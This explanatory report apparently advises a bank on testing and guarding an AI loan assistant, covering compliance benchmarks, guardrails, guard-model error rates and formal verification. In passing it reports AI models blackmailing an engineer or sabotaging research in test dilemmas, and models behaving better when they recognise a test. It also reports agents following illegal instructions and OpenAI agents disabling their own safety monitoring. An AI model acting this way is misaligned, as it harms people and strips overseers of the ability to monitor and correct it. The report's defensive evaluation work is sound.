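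Liu and colleagues found far fewer errors when each request involved only one rule. Five models from 2025 and 2026 got 2–4% of these requests wrong, but 16–49% when they had to meet the same requirements together in one reply. Across nine models and 900 combined requests, the error rate averaged 33.1%. Models had the most trouble when they had to check something before answering, such as a customer's identity, and they often answered straight away.

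The judge in that study missed 30.4% of the errors that people found and wrongly flagged 4.7% of correct replies. With the correction above, the average would be

(0.331 − 0.047) ÷ (0.696 − 0.047) ≈ 44%

This is only a rough figure, because it assumes that the judge's performance on 200 labelled replies holds for all 8,100.

The figures of 33% and 44% don't predict results on a bank's ordinary mail, because Liu and colleagues designed the requests to expose failures. Two models failed only 4% of a test that a language model wrote from the raw policies, but 32% of the test produced with the full method. Still, the method found errors in chatbots that were already in use. The public assistants of three American municipalities, Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, mishandled 44 of 90 such requests.

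Agents pose a greater risk because they can act on a bad instruction. The Aithos Foundation tested agents in simulated businesses on tasks that would break EU law, such as exploiting an elderly customer's confusion to sell a more expensive package. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports that telling the agents to obey the law, with the legal text and worked examples of breaches, raised average compliance only from 31% to 44%. But the agents also had instructions to do the illegal thing, so the test measures which of two conflicting instructions they follow. It provides little evidence about whether agents break the law unprompted. A bank could create the same conflict if its compliance department wrote one part of an assistant's instructions and its sales department wrote another.

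### How well models follow their developers' own specifications

Several studies test models against their developers' published rules. Ahmed and colleagues had each developer's models answer test prompts and then judge the answers, reasoning that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules in its own judgement. Anthropic's models scored 82%, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Google, because its models were tested against rules from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot.

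OpenAI's own test has 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of its Model Spec. Each prompt comes with a short note on what compliance means in that case. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, while the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. The researchers wrote compliant and non-compliant sample answers for each prompt and checked that the grading matched people's labels, a step the bank could easily copy.

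*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* used an automated auditor to put models under pressure and checked the flagged conversations against the developer's document on how its models should behave. Claude models' violation rate on Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0% with Sonnet 4 to 2.0% with Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI models' violation rate on the Model Spec fell from 11.7% with GPT-4o to 3.6% with GPT-5.2.

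OpenAI's test has higher failure rates than the adversarial study, even though it uses everyday prompts, probably because its scoring is stricter. Guo and Wolfe grade answers from 1 to 7 and count even a 5 as non-compliant, including for faults of style, whereas the adversarial study checks for clear violations. Scores from different tests can't be compared, but within each test newer models mostly do better. These tests don't cover the bank's rule, since a model can follow its developer's document faithfully without being able to identify what this bank regards as a promise.

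### Cases that resemble each other, or nothing real

The 3/n bound assumes independent tests, but test writers often produce many versions of the same message. If the assistant handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the next one too, so the second test adds little. For groups of *m* similar messages, statisticians use the approximation

effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

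where ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). If the 300 messages come from 30 templates with ten versions each and ρ is 0.5, the bank has the equivalent of about 55 independent tests. The upper bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%. Writing more templates would help much more than writing more versions of each.

The test messages also have to resemble those the bank receives. A 2% breach rate on disguised requests might produce very few bad letters if customers rarely disguise anything, while a 0.1% rate on an everyday question could produce hundreds. Guo and Wolfe warn that their scores are not weighted by real use or importance. The bank can use a random sample of past customer messages to estimate the breach rate and a separate set of adversarial messages to look for weaknesses. After launch, it should also label a random sample of real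 letters each month, because customers will ask things the test writers didn't think of.

Models may also recognise a test and behave better in it than they would with customers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by running most of its experiments on models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the test scenario.

### Training on the test

Those experiments also show how a test can lose its value. Anthropic had found that Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged research in fictional dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which the model behaved well. Its rate of misbehaviour on the original test fell from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the model's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more examples of this kind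 it fell to about 1%.

But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Anyone who saw only the original test would have thought the problem was nearly solved. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

Training data that looked nothing like the test produced better results. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens of this material improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the model also did better on the broader audit. Training can therefore work, but a developer can only tell whether it has by testing the model on cases that differ substantially from the training data.

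The bank faces the same problem on a smaller scale when it fine-tunes the assistant on corrected replies. It should keep some messages away from everyone who adjusts the assistant, and replace those messages once people have used them to choose between versions.

### What a pass supports

Suppose the bank draws 3,000 of last year's messages at random, runs them once through the finished assistant, and has two employees read every reply. If they find no promise, the bank can say that the breach rate for this version and similar messages is probably below 0.1%. This result doesn't cover a new loan product, another language or customers who try to trick the assistant.

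The bank should repeat the test when it changes the model's instructions or adds a document to the search index, just as it does when it changes the model. The bank can use a short set of messages for small changes and the full test for large ones, but it should decide in advance which changes count as large. Between tests, guardrails can block some of the breaches that remain.

GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes this behavioural evidence from process evidence, which is evidence of what a developer did to make its model follow the rules. Process evidence can support a test result. For example, a test that finds no violations is stronger evidence if the supplier can show that it never trained the model on the bank's messages.

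The international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, requires both kinds of evidence. An organisation has to decide what to measure, how and when, and keep the results. It also has to audit its own procedures. The standard sets no maximum breach rate, so a certificate shows that the bank has a system for managing its AI but doesn't show how often its assistant promises loans.

Banking supervisors have longer experience with testing models. In April 2026, three American agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes good practice as validating a model before its first use, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and monitoring it afterwards. It also recommends "effective challenge", criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to force changes.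 A bank should itself validate models it buys, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

All this fits the loan-scoring model well, because the bank eventually learns who repaid. The guidance doesn't cover the assistant. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to choose its own controls. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin from the US regulator of national banks, adds that the guidance is not enforceable and that the agencies plan to ask banks how they use AI. For now, a bank that wants to cap the assistant's rate of mistaken promises has to choose the limit itself and be able to defend it.

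## Enforcing rules while the model runs, and what can be proved

An assistant that does well in tests may still break the bank's rules sometimes, so the bank also needs to check the letters it writes each day. Engineers call such a check a guardrail if it sits outside the model and can block or change inputs, outputs or actions. The bank can own its guardrails even when it rents the model, because they can run on the bank's own servers, before a request leaves and after the reply comes back.

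### One letter and five checks

Suppose a customer logs in and writes:

> I've asked about my loan three times and had three different answers. My brother banks with you too, so what rate did he get? And can I sign for the flat on Friday?

Her letter touches all three of the bank's rules without using the word "complaint" or "promise".

The letter first reaches an input filter. Ordinary code can limit the letter's length and reject the wrong types of attachment, but deciding whether it is a complaint takes judgement, so the bank uses a classifier for that. If the classifier flags the letter, code immediately opens a case in the complaints queue, without involving the assistant. The bank can be sure that every flagged letter reaches the queue, but not that the classifier flags every complaint.

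The assistant then requests records through a program that takes the customer number from the login and ignores any number the assistant supplies, so a request for the brother's file returns nothing. No prompt can make the assistant reveal a record it cannot read. This holds for a proprietary model too, because the limit is in the bank's own software.

The guarantee covers records, not everything the assistant might write about the brother. A note in the customer's own file might mention his loan, or his details might be in the weights if the bank fine-tuned the assistant on old letters. The assistant could also invent a rate for him, which the customer would probably mistake for a leak. The limit also doesn't help if a thief has her password.

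The bank can restrict actions in the same way. If the assistant's account has no permission to approve loans or send mail, it can only leave a draft.

Suppose the draft reads, "Your application is still under review, but you can safely sign on Friday." An output check written in ordinary code can compare every account number in the draft with the applicant's file, but it can't recognise that the end of the sentence amounts to a promise. The bank needs a guard model to read the draft together with the rule and judge whether the draft complies.

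The guard flags the draft, and an employee rewrites it. The mail software should then send only text whose hash matches the version the employee approved, so that nobody can change it between approval and sending.

Every step goes into a log. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guardrail system for AI agents, lists useful entries, including the decision, the rule the system checked, the version of the policy and the final outcome. To make tampering evident, the bank adds to each entry a hash that also depends on the previous one:

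hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, entryₜ)

If someone alters an entry from March, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so every day the bank should deposit the latest one with an outsider, such as its auditor. The chain cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. The log also shouldn't contain the letters, because the bank will eventually have to delete personal data. The bank can store the letters separately and log only their hashes.

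| Check | What ordinary code can guarantee | What needs judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input filter | Every flagged letter reaches the complaints queue | Whether a letter is a complaint |
| Access limits | The assistant receives only this customer's records | Whether a note in them concerns someone else |
| Output check | Every account number in the draft is in her file | Whether a sentence amounts to a promise |
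| Human approval | The text sent is the text the employee approved | Whether that text is right |
| Log | Later changes to an entry are detectable | Whether the recorded decision was a good one |

The assistant should not have permission to change any of these checks, because AI agents at OpenAI weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

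### How often guard models are wrong

Published error rates for guard models vary widely. The figures below come from *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), which tested a guard on 12,000 records of agents' actions, and *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), which compared a specially tuned guard with a baseline on 607 messages.

| Guard | Violations missed | Harmless cases flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *AgentPolicyForge* | 9.9% | 9.0% |
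| Baseline in *COGNIT-Guard* | 15.4% | 35.7% |
| Tuned guard in *COGNIT-Guard* | 1.6% | 0.4% |

The tuned guard's results look excellent, but the test messages came from the same field as its training data. Its false-alarm rate is based on one error in 238 harmless messages, so the true rate could be as high as 2%. The baseline reacted strongly to sensitive words, and adding legal terms about punishment to neutral questions produced many more false alarms. A bank's guard could make the same mistake with a customer who asks what happens legally if she misses a payment.

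Some errors occur because the guard lacks information. In *AgentPolicyForge*, the record alone was enough to reach the labelled verdict in only 4,640 of the 12,000 cases. The bank's guard would need the customer's file, as the people who labelled its test replies did.

Many guard models accept a customer's written policy. *SafePyramid* (2026) found that these did well only on the simplest level of its test, and performed far worse when rules depended on one another or belonged to an unfamiliar framework. Even "Never promise a loan unless an employee has approved it" is a rule with a dependency. However, *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tested 23 models and found that explicit policy boundaries improved detection and reduced false alarms. The borderline examples that the bank wrote for its tests would therefore help the guard too.

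Once the guard is running, the bank can easily measure its block rate, but *Persona Guardrail* points out that this is not an error rate. The bank has to estimate the guard's errors from labelled samples, as it did for its judge model.

### What false alarms cost

*AdaGuard* (2026) reports that 96.25% of the cases its larger guard flagged were real violations. But half of the 1,000 test cases were violations, and when violations are rare, most flags are false, as with the backdoor scanners. If only one letter in 1,000 broke the rule, only one flag in 40 would be correct at the same error rates.

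Now suppose the bank sends a million letters a year, 1,000 of them containing a promise, and an employee spends three minutes on each flagged letter. At the *AgentPolicyForge* rates, the number of reviews is

1,000 × 0.901 + 999,000 × 0.090 ≈ 90,800

That is about 4,500 hours of work, or nearly three full-time jobs, and 99 promises would still go out. At the tuned guard's rates, about 5,200 reviews would take 260 hours, and 16 promises would go out. Running the guard costs very little by comparison. The 1.43 million API calls in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* cost about $944.

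The load also grows with the number of rules, because a single false alarm stops a letter. If 23 rules each had a 1% false-alarm rate and their errors were independent, the guard would stop 1 − 0.99²³ ≈ 21% of harmless letters. In practice, errors on different rules often coincide, so the bank should measure the combined rate directly.

A reviewer who sees 99 false alarms for every real promise may well start approving letters without reading them. The bank can check for this by planting known promises in the queue, as it does with its loan reviewers. It can also avoid many reviews by replacing each flagged sentence with a fixed one, such as "An employee will write to you when we have decided." A false alarm then makes the letter duller but doesn't take up a reviewer's time. Asking the assistant to rewrite the letter until the guard accepts it is riskier, because repeated rewriting favours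 promises that the guard fails to recognise.

### What formal verification adds

A test tries some inputs. Formal verification proves a property for every input in a defined set:

for every x in X, P(f(x)) is true

Here *f* is the program or network, *X* is the set of inputs and *P* is the property. A proof requires an exact mathematical description of all three. If all three can be described this way, a proof is much stronger than any number of passed tests, but it applies only to *f*, *X* and *P* as described.

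### Bounds on small neural networks

Suppose a tiny scoring network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and calculates

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

refusal score = 0.55 + a − b

The bank refuses a loan if the applicant's score is 0.50 or above. An applicant with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2 scores 0.15, so the bank approves her. It wants to prove that an error of up to 0.1 in either input could not have led to a refusal.

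With x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, *a* is at most 0.5 and *b* is at least 0.5. This limits the score to at most 0.55, which is too high to rule out a refusal. The bound is higher than necessary because *a* reaches its highest value and *b* its lowest at different inputs. Splitting both ranges in half gives four smaller boxes, and the same calculation gives a bound of 0.45 or less in each, so four short calculations prove the property for infinitely many inputs.

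Halving the range of each of 30 inputs produces over a billion boxes, so the better tools calculate tighter bounds and choose carefully where to split.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports how 13 neural network verification tools performed. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. Claude wrote most of the second-placed tool over two months.

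The largest network in the contest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems ranged from a change to one pixel to small changes across the whole image. Most of the other networks were far smaller. One benchmark used transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but its designers limited them to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters because transformers are hard to verify. The smaller Apertus model has eight billion parameters, almost 60 times as many as the image classifier.

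Even on one fairly small image classifier, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 14% of 10,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each. The tools can also be wrong, and one returned 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers' long-term goal is for tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

A bank could use these methods on its loan-scoring model if the model were a small network. It might try to prove that a higher income, with everything else equal, never raises the probability of refusal. The contest's new file format can express this property, which compares two runs of the same network.

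The contest also included a text filter with about 4,000 parameters. Its designers took a sentence, such as one asking whether the user is talking to a robot, and generated variations with the same meaning. A language model turned each variation into a list of 30 numbers. The task was to prove that the filter gives the right answer for every point in the smallest box containing all those lists. The bank could do this for its complaints filter, but a customer might phrase a complaint in a way that falls outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

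### Checking an answer against written rules

Another approach leaves the model unverified and checks its answer with logic. Suppose the bank's policy is that customers may postpone a payment if they have had an account for at least two years and missed no payment in the past year. A person encodes it as

may postpone ⇔ (years ≥ 2) and (missed = 0)

The assistant tells a customer that she may postpone, but her file shows three years and one missed payment. A program called a solver finds that the rule, the file and the assistant's statement cannot all be true, so the bank blocks the letter. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) describes this kind of check for chatbots, using the solver Z3.

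The solver's reasoning is reliable, but a person or a program first has to translate language into logic. This means deciding, for example, whether a payment that arrived two days late counts as missed, or whether "you should be fine to skip March" means that she may postpone. *FOL-Proof* (2026) notes that language models frequently mistranslate such statements, and that logical checking therefore moves the risk of error to the translation.

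*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several checks on the translation of a policy into formal rules. Its software splits the policy into numbered requirements and confirms that every requirement has at least one rule and every rule has a requirement. A model then translates each rule back into ordinary language without seeing the original, to reveal differences in meaning. Finally, a judge model compares the rules' verdicts on recorded cases with its own reading of the policy, which could be wrong.

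In *interwhen* (2026), a language model turns the policy into a specification, then writes code that checks compliance, along with a proof that the code matches the specification. The proof rules out errors where the code departs from the specification, but a mistake in the specification itself would carry over into the proven code.

A bank translates its policy only when the policy changes, so a lawyer and a programmer have time to check every rule. They cannot check the translation of every letter in the same way. The bank could instead have the assistant fill in a form, with a box for "may postpone", and have ordinary code write the sentence from it. The solver would then check exactly what the customer reads.

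### Proofs about the software around the model

Formal verification can prove the most about ordinary software, and AI has recently greatly reduced the effort it takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Such work had previously taken experts years.

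The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how the team turned what each test checks into a mathematical property. For any input under 64 MB, the compiled program must exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the Rocq proof checker verified them. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have covered them all.

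Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. Nobody has to read them, because a program checks them, and that checker is small enough for people to verify thoroughly. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that language models suit this work well because the checker rejects any nonsense a model writes, and the model has to try again.

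People still have to read the property and the assumptions. The 123-library proofs cover only the chosen entry points, in a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V chips with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory. Claude also patched some bugs, and a proof about a patched library does not apply to a bank running the unpatched version. Even a proven library could read a payslip without crashing and return the wrong salary. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and model. Their company sells this expertise, but the 123-library project supports their argument.

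RISC-V is also much less common than x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 30 October 2026) presents a proof that covers an entire Linux program on x86. The proof applies to the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

For the assistant, the most useful thing to prove is probably the access limit:

for every login *s* and request *q*, every record in fetch(*s*, *q*) belongs to the customer logged in as *s*

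The request *q* can be anything, so the proof would need no assumptions about the model that sends it. It would hold for a proprietary model, a model with a backdoor, or one that an attacker had hijacked. The bank would still have to trust its login system and the ownership data in its records.

### Why "never promises a loan" has no such proof

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible 2,000-token requests has about 10,000 digits. The number of inputs in the 123-library proofs has far more digits, so the number of possible requests is not the main obstacle.

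A more basic problem is that "promise" has no mathematical definition, since the bank's own definition depends on a reasonable customer's judgement. The bank could instead define a promise as any text its guard model flags, and have code block all such text. That rule would hold with certainty, but the guard model could still miss real promises or flag text that contains none.

Even if a rule were defined perfectly, a proof that the model follows it would have to account for the model's calculation. Programmers write ordinary code in steps that a proof can follow, such as a loop that stops at the end of a file. Nobody knows how to break a calculation with billions of weights into steps like these, and simple bounds on its results tend to get looser with more layers.

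If a model chooses its tokens at random, the claim that it never makes a promise is usually false anyway. The model gives every token a probability above zero, so the probability of any particular promise, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities, is also above zero, though it may be tiny. Many services exclude the least likely tokens, which makes some texts impossible, but this doesn't guarantee that every promise is impossible.

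If the bank needs certainty, it can have the assistant choose from 50 complete letters that lawyers have approved instead of writing its own, with code rejecting anything else. People can read all 50 and make sure that none contains a promise. The assistant could still choose the wrong letter, and the customer who asked about signing on Friday might learn only that the bank has not decided yet.
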